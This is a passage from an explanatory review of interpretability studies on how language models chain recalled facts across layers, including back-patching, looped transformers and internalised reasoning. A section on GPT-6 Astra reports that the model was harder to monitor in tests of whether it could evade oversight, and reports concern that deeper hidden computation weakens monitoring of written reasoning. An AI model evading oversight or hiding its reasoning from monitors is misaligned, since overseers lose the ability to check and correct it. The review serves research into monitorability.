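The same order appeared when the calculation had nothing to do with the text being written. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 mentally while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

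### Hopping too late

The layer-by-layer account for recalled facts comes largely from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly when the prompt left out "Imagine" or "the performer of".

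They used Patchscopes, which has the model put an activation into words, to look for Lennon at the end of the description (the token "Imagine") and for Ono at the end of the prompt (the token "is"). The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared when the model answered correctly. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity first appears | Answer first appears | Failed questions repaired |
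|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared in earlier layers than the answer. Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at the end of the description in 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions, and the answer at the end of the prompt in 71% to 86%.

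The model produces its answer at the last position, "is", so the result must move there from "Imagine". Biran and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to "Imagine", seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They also used two methods to look for Lennon at the last position. At least one of the three tests detected a transfer, mostly in the middle layers, in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions.

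This suggested an explanation for why models get some questions wrong despite storing both facts. If a network identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They ran a prompt, recorded the activation at one position in a later layer, then ran the prompt again and inserted that activation at the same position in an earlier layer. The network could then process the partial result with layers it had already used.

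Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and on which of the two positions the researchers patched. But they counted a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so a failed question could get hundreds of attempts, and some may have produced the right answer by chance. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, since only some combinations work and nobody knows in advance which ones. They expect written reasoning to be far more effective.

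At the last position in LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching succeeded most often when it moved activations from upper layers into lower ones. We would expect this if the model needed to use the facts stored in its lower layers a second time.

Other results in the paper fit the account less well. If a late first hop caused the failures, the bridge entity should appear later in failed questions than in correct ones. It did in four of the six models, but the delay reached three layers only in LLaMA 3 8B. In LLaMA 3 70B, both the bridge entity and the answer had typically appeared by layer 31 of 80. That left plenty of layers, although they may be bad at looking up facts.

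In three of the models, the answer to the first step, such as "John Lennon", first appeared at the last position later, on average, than the final answer did (at layer 35.2 compared with 30.7 in LLaMA 3 70B). These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't prove that the order was reversed in any one question. But they don't fit a strict sequence in which the name "John Lennon" reaches the last position and the model then looks up his spouse there.

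### When the bridge entity wins

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studies a harder word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In the Lennon question, the model has read both relations by the time it reaches "Imagine". Here it reaches "mother" before it has read the second relation, "spouse".

They first traced how Llama 2 7B handles a single hop. Roughly layers 7 to 20 turn a name into a set of associations, which for Mozart includes both parents. Layers 20 to 31 combine the associations with the relation, so that "mother" selects Maria and "father" selects Leopold. A two-hop question needs this sequence twice, but the first pass already ends near the top of the network.

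The researchers then gave the model 568 two-hop questions in which the subject, the bridge entity and the answer were all people. It answered 52.3% correctly. In 42.4% of cases it gave the bridge entity, like answering "Maria" to the question about her spouse. In the remaining 5.3% it skipped the first relation, like naming Mozart's own wife.

When the model wrongly gave the bridge entity, the last position drew heavily on information from "mother" at around layer 28. That left layers 28 to 31 to look up Maria's spouse. They raised the score for Leopold, but the same information raised the score for Maria even more. Yu and colleagues therefore only partly agree with Biran and colleagues. They agree that the second hop starts too late, but they find that some of the knowledge it needs is still available in the upper layers, and that the answer scores lower than the bridge entity.

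Their remedy, back attention, is a small added component that lets a low layer read the high-layer activations from a first pass before the network runs again. Adding the component at layer 6 and training it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5% to 47.8%. This comparison favors the method because the original model was not trained on the task, so some of the gain may come from the training alone.

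A test on sums of three numbers gives better evidence that depth matters. The researchers added the component to one layer of LLaMA 7B at a time and trained it the same way each time. Accuracy was 67.1% without the component and peaked at 93.2% with it at layer 6. Accuracy fell steadily as they moved the component above layer 6, where fewer layers remained to use what it retrieved. Below layer 6, the results fluctuated.

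### Learning two instructions at different depths

The layer-by-layer pattern also appears when the steps are operations on words. *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, by Yang and colleagues, used 15 two-step tasks, such as turning "fast" into "Slow", to find where four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters pick up each step. Each prompt included five worked examples.

The researchers blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. When they blocked it from the first layer, the model couldn't identify the task. When they blocked it from a somewhat higher layer, the model tended to do only part of the task, for example giving "slow" instead of "Slow". When they blocked it from a higher layer still, the model completed both steps. On a plot against the blocking layer, accuracy on the partial answer falls as accuracy on the full answer rises, so the two lines form an X. The models apparently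 inferred one rule from the examples at a lower layer than the other.

The logit lens showed a similar shift when the models ran normally. The partial answer peaked in the middle layers, and the full answer overtook it a few layers later.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks helped produce such a clean pattern, because most of them pair two very different kinds of step, such as recalling a fact and changing its format. They also counted the result of either step as a partial answer, so for "fast" it could be "slow" or "Fast". An X therefore shows that the model learned one step before the other, but not which came first.

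The results were less clear with more realistic instructions. The researchers used 69 prompts with requirements about content, format and tone, and hid only the requirements from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Compliance with format requirements jumped once the model could read them up to a layer between 17 and 20. Compliance with the other two kinds improved gradually across many layers, with no clear point where one finished and the next began.

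### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Most of the evidence so far comes from two-step tasks. Liu and colleagues used questions with up to four hops and found many cases where the final answer became readable before the first bridge entity. They call this layer-order inversion.

They applied Patchscopes to questions for which GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B had correctly answered both the full question and each separate hop. For each question, they recorded the earliest layer at which the first bridge entity appeared at the end of the subject's name, and the earliest at which the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column covers only questions for which both entities appeared.

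| Hops | First bridge entity, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Answer appeared first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues write that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true on average, but the answer came first in more than a third of the individual two-hop questions. Biran and colleagues' averages could have hidden similar cases.

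There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Patchscopes gives noisy descriptions of shallow layers, and Liu and colleagues point out that these often mention common entities such as countries and cities. Because they record the earliest layer at which each entity appears, a single chance match at a low layer can make the answer appear first. When they discarded the 90% of descriptions least similar to the question, the four-hop gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared before the final answer on average for every number of hops.

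Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls likely answers from the whole context as well as working through the hops. If some early answers are real, this could explain how the model reaches the end of a chain before the beginning. For example, when a question asks for the capital of the country where the performer of "Imagine" was born, the words "capital", "country" and "Imagine" already make London a decent guess. The last position could recall London in a shallow layer while other positions are still identifying Lennon. Deeper attention layers would then gather the evidence and select an answer.

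They describe the model's prediction as a sum over routes:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid \text{question})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \pi, \text{question}).$$

Here $\pi$ is a route from the question to the answer. The two main routes are the hop-by-hop chain and direct recall from context. On this account, studies of two-hop questions found an orderly sequence of steps because the chain is usually the most probable route for such questions. Direct recall should matter more when the chain is long or the model is weak.

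To test whether the early recall affects the answer, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject's name in one run, corrupting the activations that depended on it. They then copied a single corrupted activation into a clean run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting shallow activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than corrupting those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, corrupting the last few tokens lowered it much less than corrupting the subject.

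These results don't match the decoding results as closely as the theory requires. Answers appeared early in Llama 3, but it made little use of the activations in question. GPT-J relied on them, but its answers didn't appear early on average. Direct recall probably contributes to some answers, and the GPT-J result is decent evidence for that. The reversed order in Llama 3 is weak evidence, because the early answers may have had little effect on the model's output.

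Biran and colleagues think back-patching works by giving the second hop access to the lower layers, while Liu and colleagues think it strengthens the early recall of likely answers. Back-patching should correct failed answers either way, so it can't settle the disagreement. Anthropic's swaps distinguish the two explanations better, since swapping the intermediate answer took effect earlier in the network than swapping the final answer. But those were two-hop questions, on which the explanations differ least. Trying the same swaps on four-hop questions would be a stronger test.

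### Compositional and direct processing

Some questions that appear to need two steps may take a language model only one. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) looked for such cases by comparing many tasks of the form $g(f(x))$. In one task, $x$ is an English word, $f$ gives its opposite and $g$ translates the result into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, $x$ is a film, $f$ gives its director and $g$ gives the director's year of birth.

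They showed Llama 3 3B ten examples of a task, followed by a new input, and applied the logit lens at each layer. They scored each question by the highest reciprocal rank that an intermediate result reached at any layer. A score of 1 means that the intermediate was the lens's top token at some layer, and 0.1 means that its best rank was tenth. They included only questions for which the model answered both steps correctly on their own and also got the full task right.

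In nearly every antonym question, the opposite of the English word appeared before its translation, which Khandelwal and Pavlick call compositional processing. In nearly every film question, the model gave the right year without the director becoming readable, which they call direct processing. Across all tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most were clearly one kind or the other. Even tasks with the same structure could differ, as adding 10 to a number and doubling it left a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling it.

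How well the model did on a task was only weakly related to which kind of processing it used ($r^2 = 0.22$). A much better predictor was whether one fixed shift could take the model from its representation of the input to its representation of the answer:

$$u(g(f(x))) \approx v(x) + b.$$

Here $v(x)$ is the input's embedding, the vector the network starts with, and $u$ is the vector the unembedding uses to score the answer's first token. The vector $b$ is the same for every example of a task. The researchers fitted $b$ on 100 examples and checked how close it came to the right answer on the rest. Tasks with a better fit showed weaker signs of an intermediate step ($r^2 = 0.65$).

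Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models compute a relation in a single step when training has given them a good representation of it, and combine steps otherwise. This makes sense, because a model has little need to identify a film's director if adding one vector to any film's representation brings it close to that of the director's year of birth. When no such vector exists, as with antonyms in Spanish, the model has to build the answer in stages.

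The correlation is based on only 12 tasks. It was about as strong in four other models, with $r^2$ between 0.61 and 0.75, but fell to 0.30 when the researchers read the activations with a version of Patchscopes. It may also be partly due to years of birth all being similar numbers, so that one shift could come close to most of them without capturing anything about particular films.

The film answers may also not be direct, because the director could be present in a form that the logit lens can't read. Khandelwal and Pavlick checked some tasks for this by copying activations between runs. When they took an activation from a run that was translating one word's opposite into German and inserted it into a run that was translating another word's opposite into Spanish, the model became more likely to give the Spanish for the first word's opposite, so it had applied the second run's translation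 step to the inserted opposite. These effects were generally clearer in examples with a readable intermediate. But the test needs two tasks that share a first step, and no other task shares the film task's first step, so they couldn't use it to check their best example of direct processing.

The prompts may also have encouraged direct processing. They contained only inputs and answers, such as a film and a year, without mentioning a director, whereas Biran and colleagues' prompts named both relations. A model could compute the answer differently for "*Cape Fear*: 1942" than for a question about the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*.

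We can't work out how many steps a network needs by counting the hops in a question. A two-hop question that a single shift can answer may need no more layers than a one-hop question.

### How depth limits the number of hops

For questions that do need a chain, a model with more layers should be able to complete more hops. Khandelwal and Pavlick's results suggest that this benefit has a limit. On four of their tasks, the compositionality gap of Llama 3 models fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. Larger models are usually deeper, but they also differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of depth. Some failures may also have occurred because the models inferred the wrong task from the examples. When the researchers stated the task in words, the 70-billion model's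 gap was much smaller.

A network with a given number of layers can follow fewer hops through recalled facts than through a table in the prompt. When the prompt supplies every link, the network can join links in parallel and double the distance covered in each round. It can't easily do this with recalled facts, because joining the third and fourth hops before finishing the second would require looking up the facts for every entity that the second hop might produce.

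Extra layers also help only if they can look up the facts that the later hops need. A looped transformer avoids this problem by reusing the same layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026. After the activations pass through the model's 22 layers, they return to the first layer and go through the whole stack again. The input therefore passes through 44 layers, although the model stores weights for only 22.

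In the question about "Imagine", the first pass could identify John Lennon, and the second would start with Lennon already represented. The layers that were too low to help with the second hop on the first pass could then contribute to it. Back-patching does this manually, but a looped model has learned during training to use the second pass.

Yu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on addition. A one-layer transformer scored 83.8%, and a two-layer transformer scored 92.5%. A one-layer transformer with back attention, which ran its only layer a second time using the results of the first pass, scored 93.8%.

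Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which looping (reusing the same blocks) barely changed how much models could memorise but improved their performance on multi-step mathematics. The extra steps from looping take about as much computation as extra layers would. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes because a third brought only a small improvement.

A looped model is still limited by its number of passes. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192. Other designs let the number of passes vary, including one 3.5-billion-parameter model in which the user can choose it. That model's scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off after about eight passes, while its scores on school mathematics and programming kept rising.

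### What is known about GPT-6 Astra's depth

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Some safety researchers were alarmed, because a model that can take many more steps internally has less need to write them down. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reported in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

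OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is roughly the longest chain of operations between the input and the next token, including every pass through a reused layer. His statement therefore implies a limit on how much Astra can loop, but it does not show how many layers Astra has or whether it is deeper than GPT-5.6 Sol.

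Accounts differ on whether OpenAI has confirmed the looping. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of the looped architecture, which implies at least some use. Raschka, writing a few days later, says there is no official confirmation. He considers looping highly likely, given the report and the promising research on the method, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. He attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data.

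*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes the statement to mean that Astra's hidden depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. This reading seems too reassuring. If each hop takes a fixed number of layers, doubling the depth doubles the number of hops, and the difference between two hops and four matters to anyone relying on written reasoning.

Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, so the comparison doesn't show that greater depth explains why Astra can chain more recalled facts than Sol. GPT-4 also failed most of the two-hop questions in the January 2026 test. Astra was asked different questions, but doubling the depth of such a model seems unlikely to be enough for the four or five hops that the tester estimated for Astra. Astra probably also recalls facts more reliably or gets more done in each layer.

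OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026). Pachocki agrees that monitoring written reasoning is becoming less dependable, but says the reasons don't depend on changes in architecture. Raschka suggests that more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes that need correcting. Outsiders can't check either explanation on Astra, but they could test the effect of looping on an open model by changing the number of passes and measuring how many hops it can complete without written reasoning.

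## How training produces internal decomposition, and when it does not

In pretraining, a model that has memorised that Bob's mother's boss is Mary gets the same credit as one that looks up Bob's mother and then her boss. The best argument that a model would learn to compose facts anyway is that composing takes less storage.

Suppose there are 1,000 people and 10 relations, such as mother and boss, and each relation links every person to one other person. That gives 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 single facts. A two-hop question combines a person with two relations, so there are up to 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 two-hop facts. Memorising them all takes ten times as many entries as storing the single facts and composing them when needed. Memorising all the three-hop facts takes a hundred times as many.

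Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, express this in bits. Picking out one of $N$ people takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 10 bits when $N$ is 1,000. With $R$ relations, the costs are:

| What the model stores | Bits | In the example |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every two-hop answer | $N R^2 \log_2 N$ | about 1,000,000 |
| Every single fact, once | $N R \log_2 N$ | about 100,000 |
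| Every single fact, twice | $2 N R \log_2 N$ | about 200,000 |

A computer program could store one table of facts and use it for both hops. An ordinary transformer can't easily do this because, as Biran and colleagues argued, the second hop may start too late to use the lower layers. The model may therefore need one copy of the facts in lower layers for the first hop and another in higher layers for the second. Even with two copies, composing takes only a fifth of the storage in this example.

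In practice the saving is smaller, because a model only has to memorise the combinations that appear in its training data. Training also doesn't always find the more compact solution.

### A late switch from memorising to composing

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 random facts, 40,000 in total. The researchers showed the models 5% of these facts only individually. They combined the other 95% into two-hop facts, put some of these in the training data and kept others for testing.

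In the main run, the training data had 7.2 two-hop facts for every single-hop fact that could appear in them. After about 14,000 steps, the model had memorised the answers and got more than 99% of the training data right, but it had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations. With further training, accuracy on new combinations rose to almost 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This kind of jump, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

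Applying the logit lens and copying activations between runs at different points in training showed what had changed. Once the model could handle new combinations, its lower layers looked up the first fact and represented the bridge entity at layer 5. The upper layers then combined the bridge entity with the second relation to find the answer. The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 while the model was memorising, but replacing that activation at that stage had very little effect on the answer.

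The storage argument offers an explanation for the jump. Let $\phi$ be the number of two-hop facts in the training data for each single fact. Per single fact, the model has to store

$$1 + \phi \ \text{ entries to memorise}, \qquad \text{at most } 2 \ \text{ entries to compose}.$$

With $\phi = 7.2$, that is 8.2 entries compared with 2. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also included weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero and so favours solutions that need less storage. Stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier, as this explanation predicts, and so did a higher $\phi$. At $\phi = 18$, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities without changing $\phi$ made no difference.

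The model never learned to combine the held-out facts, even after 2 million training steps. It had learned each fact individually, but nothing in training had led it to store a second copy in the upper layers.

This problem didn't arise when Wang and colleagues trained another model to identify which of two entities had the higher value on an attribute such as age. This model also learned late, but it could then compare facts it had only seen on their own. The lower layers look up both values at the same time, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. This may be why much larger models are so much better at adding two recalled numbers than at using the result to look up something else.

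Johnston and colleagues found indirect evidence that models that compose facts store them twice. They trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 fictional people. Earlier research had found that a fully trained transformer holds about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so they could compare how much each model had learned with the three storage requirements in the table above. Storing every fact twice fitted best. When models wrote out the intermediate answer, the results came closer to storing each fact once. The 2-bit estimate is rough, though, since the same setup gave about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts.

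Their probes decoded the bridge entity no more easily from models that seemed to compose facts than from models that had memorised the answers. The composing models apparently used the bridge entity without making it readable to a linear probe, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiment it was readable before the model used it. Both results make decoding a poor way to tell whether a model has learned to compose.

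Johnston and colleagues also found a case in which models never learned to compose, although composing needs less capacity than memorising. They cut the number of relations from 17 to 4 and gave the models ten two-hop questions for every single-hop one. With fewer relations, each two-hop answer came up more often, so memorising it improved the score more than learning a single fact did. Small models used up their capacity on two-hop answers and had none left for the single facts. To start composing, they would have had to forget some of those answers, which would have made their predictions worse before it made them better. They therefore kept memorising, although they had enough capacity to do much better by composing.

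### Facts that a model has never used as a second hop

Wang and colleagues' test combined two set-aside facts, so it couldn't show which hop caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested each hop separately. Their model first learned to answer new combinations of ordinary facts. Much later, it learned to use a set-aside fact as the first hop, but it never learned to use one as the second.

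They then removed selected facts from the second hop of the training questions but kept them in the first. The model failed on new questions that needed one of these facts as the second hop, and its performance on other questions didn't change. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable earlier. The model could learn to answer new combinations from two-hop examples alone, without seeing the facts on their own, although this took longer.

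During the memorising stage, the logit lens could already decode the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases, but the activation for an entity depended on which question had led to it. As the model learned to compose, the activations for the same entity became more alike, and the researchers could move an activation from one question to another and get the matching answer. Consistent activations weren't enough by themselves for the model to answer new questions, since in larger models and on three-hop questions they formed well before it could do so.

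*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* explains why the second hop is harder. Suppose a model learns that Hay was born in a town called Showing. When a question names Hay, the lower layers find "Showing" and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. When a question asks where Russ's wife was born, the lower layers first have to find Hay, which leaves the upper layers to find "Showing". But learning the single fact only trained the upper layers to output an answer that the lower layers had already found.

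The paper tested this by fitting a linear map from layer 5 activations to last-layer activations. The map fit almost perfectly for single-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers only pass the answer on, but much worse for two-hop questions.

Two attempts to repair the model give stronger evidence. In one, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the set-aside facts, presenting each fact as activations instead of words. The model then did much better on two-hop questions that needed those facts, even though this extra training contained no two-hop questions.

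In the other, they turned the model into a looped transformer by making its top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. It could then use set-aside facts as second hops:

| Looped model and data | Only the second hop set aside | Both hops set aside |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts in sentences | 79% | 66% |
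| Llama-style, real facts in sentences | 74% | 62% |

Sharing weights also made the bridge entity's activation more like that of an ordinary input. The cosine similarity between its activation at layer 5 and the activation for its name at layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This is good evidence that ordinary transformers fail partly because they can't reuse the facts stored in their lower layers. It doesn't rule out Wang and colleagues' explanation that the model lacks a second copy of the facts, because looping would solve either problem.

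### Teaching language models invented facts

These were small models trained from scratch, mostly on strings of symbols. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, released in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, used pretrained models instead: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The researchers invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned the models on these facts, using 30 phrasings of each question and answer.

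For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, both with and without written reasoning, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the training data included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. The models recalled the single facts and did well on the test when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they could not. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the correct answer was about as probable as a random answer from another test question.

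The researchers tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B:

- **Putting the facts in the right order.** They trained only the lower layers on the first facts and only higher layers on the second facts, then trained the whole model on two-hop questions. It still scored at chance. The order of the layers was unlikely to be the whole problem anyway, since about half of the pairs should have ended up in the right order by luck.
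- **Training the model to find the bridge entity.** They added a training target that rewarded the model for representing "Hay" at a middle layer when it read "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The results from small transformers suggest why the first remedy failed. The higher layers had learned to produce "Showing" when the question named Hay, but not when Hay was the result of an earlier lookup. The paper similarly suggests that the form in which a model represents "Hay" as an answer may not work as the input to another lookup. Even if the second remedy had worked, it would have covered only half of the task, because it never trained the model to use the bridge entity.

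Training on this data may also have done little to favour composition over memorisation, because composition would not have reduced the number of facts to store. The 450 demonstrated pairs contain 900 single facts and 450 two-hop facts, so memorising them takes 1,350 entries. By Wang and colleagues' count, composing would also take 1,350, made up of the same 900 single facts and a second copy of the 450 that serve as second hops.

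Llama did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, and when the prompt contained them among ten unrelated pairs. The same-document result is weak evidence that the model combined the facts because, as the researchers point out, a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ".

The most convincing success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created Nadia's favourite language. Llama had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions,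 or roughly 30% of those for which it recalled both facts.

Llama must have used the fact about Scala to find the answer. It couldn't have memorised the answer, because Nadia doesn't exist: no pretraining document could have linked her to Odersky, and the fine-tuning data linked her only to Scala. A model that ignored Nadia and guessed a well-known programmer would sometimes be right, but Llama did clearly better than chance.

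The paper concludes that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. But in these experiments the real fact was always the second hop. This result is what we would expect if a model can use a fact as a second hop only after seeing it used that way in training, since pretraining could have included such uses of the fact about Scala but not of the invented fact about Hay. If this explanation is right, the model should fail when the order is reversed, with a real first fact and an invented second one.

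Models that fail to compose invented facts learned in fine-tuning may still be able to compose facts learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning shows a model each fact in a few templates over a short period, whereas pretraining presents well-known facts in many contexts. The researchers argue that the two kinds of learning are similar because both have a known weakness, in which a model that learns "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". That is some evidence of similarity, but the two could still differ in how well they make facts usable in a second hop.

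### From small experiments to frontier models

Ordinary pretraining can take a long time to teach even the simplest two-hop reasoning. In the birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, the prompt contained every fact needed. For example, a model might be told that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, then have to give Bob's birth year. Even the largest transformers had only begun to learn this skill, scoring about 50% when guessing among the three possible years would score 33.3%.

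The models didn't need to recall anything, so a missing second copy of a fact can't explain why they did so badly. Changing the wording or asking about something other than birth years made little difference. The paper recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, because basic skills of this kind were hard to add afterwards in earlier experiments. Each of the largest runs costs roughly $100,000, so few researchers can afford to study how the skill develops.

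Frontier models have since become much better at two-hop questions, including those that combine unrelated recalled facts. The experiments above don't explain this improvement, and developers don't publish the training data needed to determine its cause. The following explanations are conjectures, though each has some support.

The most plausible explanation is that training text often uses well-known facts as second hops. Suppose an article about a Finnish composer says that he returned to his country's capital, and the next word is "Helsinki". To predict that word without having memorised its link to the composer, a model has to work out the country and then look up its capital. Text like this would train the upper layers to find capitals from countries that the sentence doesn't name. It is harder to think of ordinary text that requires a model to work out an unstated year and then recall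 who won a Nobel Prize that year. This could be why older models did so well on questions that went through a country and so badly on those that went through a year.

Researchers could check this on an open model with public training data. They would look for facts that the model recalls well but that almost never appear as second hops in that data, then test whether the model can use them as second hops.

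Size probably helps too, because a larger model has more room for second copies of facts. Longer training could give it time to switch from memorising to composing, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But that switch required many combinations per fact, and we don't know whether real text contains enough. If GPT-6 Astra uses looping, second copies would be less necessary.

### Training on written steps, then removing them

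The written reasoning in pretraining text may teach a model steps that it couldn't learn from answers alone. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, introduced a way to do this deliberately. To teach a model to multiply 12 by 34, they first train it to write 48 + 360 and then 408. They gradually remove the intermediate steps as training continues, until the model has to produce 408 without writing them first.

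Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that this can work on a problem that defeats training on answers alone. The input is a list of $n$ numbers $b_1, \dots, b_n$, each either 1 or −1. The answer is the product of the numbers at $k$ secret positions $S$:

$$y = \prod_{j \in S} b_j.$$

The task is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't improve the predictions. With 16 secret positions, a model that has found 15 of them can do no better than a coin toss, because the number in the remaining position decides whether the answer is 1 or −1. Training makes small changes that improve the predictions, and here almost no small change improves them. Earlier work had proved that gradient-based training on answers alone can't do meaningfully better than guessing with any practical number of examples and training steps. Wei and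 colleagues had more success with plain questions and answers, but their models were pretrained.

Written steps break the problem into parts that a model can learn separately. The steps multiply the 16 secret numbers in pairs, then multiply the 8 results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. Each product depends on only two earlier numbers, so finding the right pair immediately improves the model's prediction.

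Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this task with 30 numbers, 16 of them secret. They began with all the steps visible and then blanked them out one level at a time. The error jumped after each removal, then quickly fell. By the end, the model answered every test example correctly from the original numbers alone. Each layer computed one level of the calculation, and its attention focused on the two numbers being multiplied at each step.

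This is a very clear case of internal decomposition, but the researchers built much of it into the network. They assigned one level of the calculation to each layer in advance, restricted what each position could attend to, and fixed the function that multiplies two numbers. The result shows that removing written steps can produce matching internal ones, but an ordinary transformer might not arrange them this way.

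Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning through Internalization* that a network's internal steps needn't match the written ones. In their main task, the network kept a running total, replacing it after each addition with its remainder on division by a fixed number. If the inputs are 3, 5 and 6 and the divisor is 7, the written steps are 3, 1 and 0. Training on final answers alone failed for sequences of 15 to 25 numbers. Training with written steps worked, and after the researchers gradually removed the steps, many of the networks could still give the right answer immediately.

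Some of these networks had only one layer, so they couldn't have done 25 additions one after another. A network can instead add all the numbers and take the remainder once, since 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 also leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 7. For networks of the same size, making the layers wider helped more than adding layers, which also counts against the idea that each written step turns into a layer.

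Networks that had learned to skip the steps were faster, but they did much worse on sequences with unusually high or low totals. Networks that wrote out their steps did almost as well on these sequences as on ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that finding the remainder of a sum of many numbers at once is hard to learn from random examples. The total of 25 random numbers from 0 to 6 can be as high as 150, but it is nearly always between 45 and 105. A network that has rarely been trained on totals outside that range may handle them badly. A network that adds one number at a time and takes the remainder at each step never computes a sum above 12.

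Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the problem of the secret positions from written steps. It ends up counting how many of the numbers in those positions have one of the two possible values and checking whether the count is odd. Huang and colleagues' network gets the same answers by multiplying pairs, layer by layer. Both networks learned from written partial results, but a researcher looking for the partial products would find them only in the one that multiplies pairs. So a model that learned from written reasoning may not go through the same steps internally.

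Removing the written steps gradually may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers on a random mixture of examples with anywhere from none to all of the steps written out, plus a hint about how long the answer should be. The same network could learn both to write the full solution and to answer immediately. Pretraining text also contains solutions with varying amounts of detail, so it might teach language models to skip steps in a similar way, but nobody has shown that it does.

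## What can be read from the weights alone

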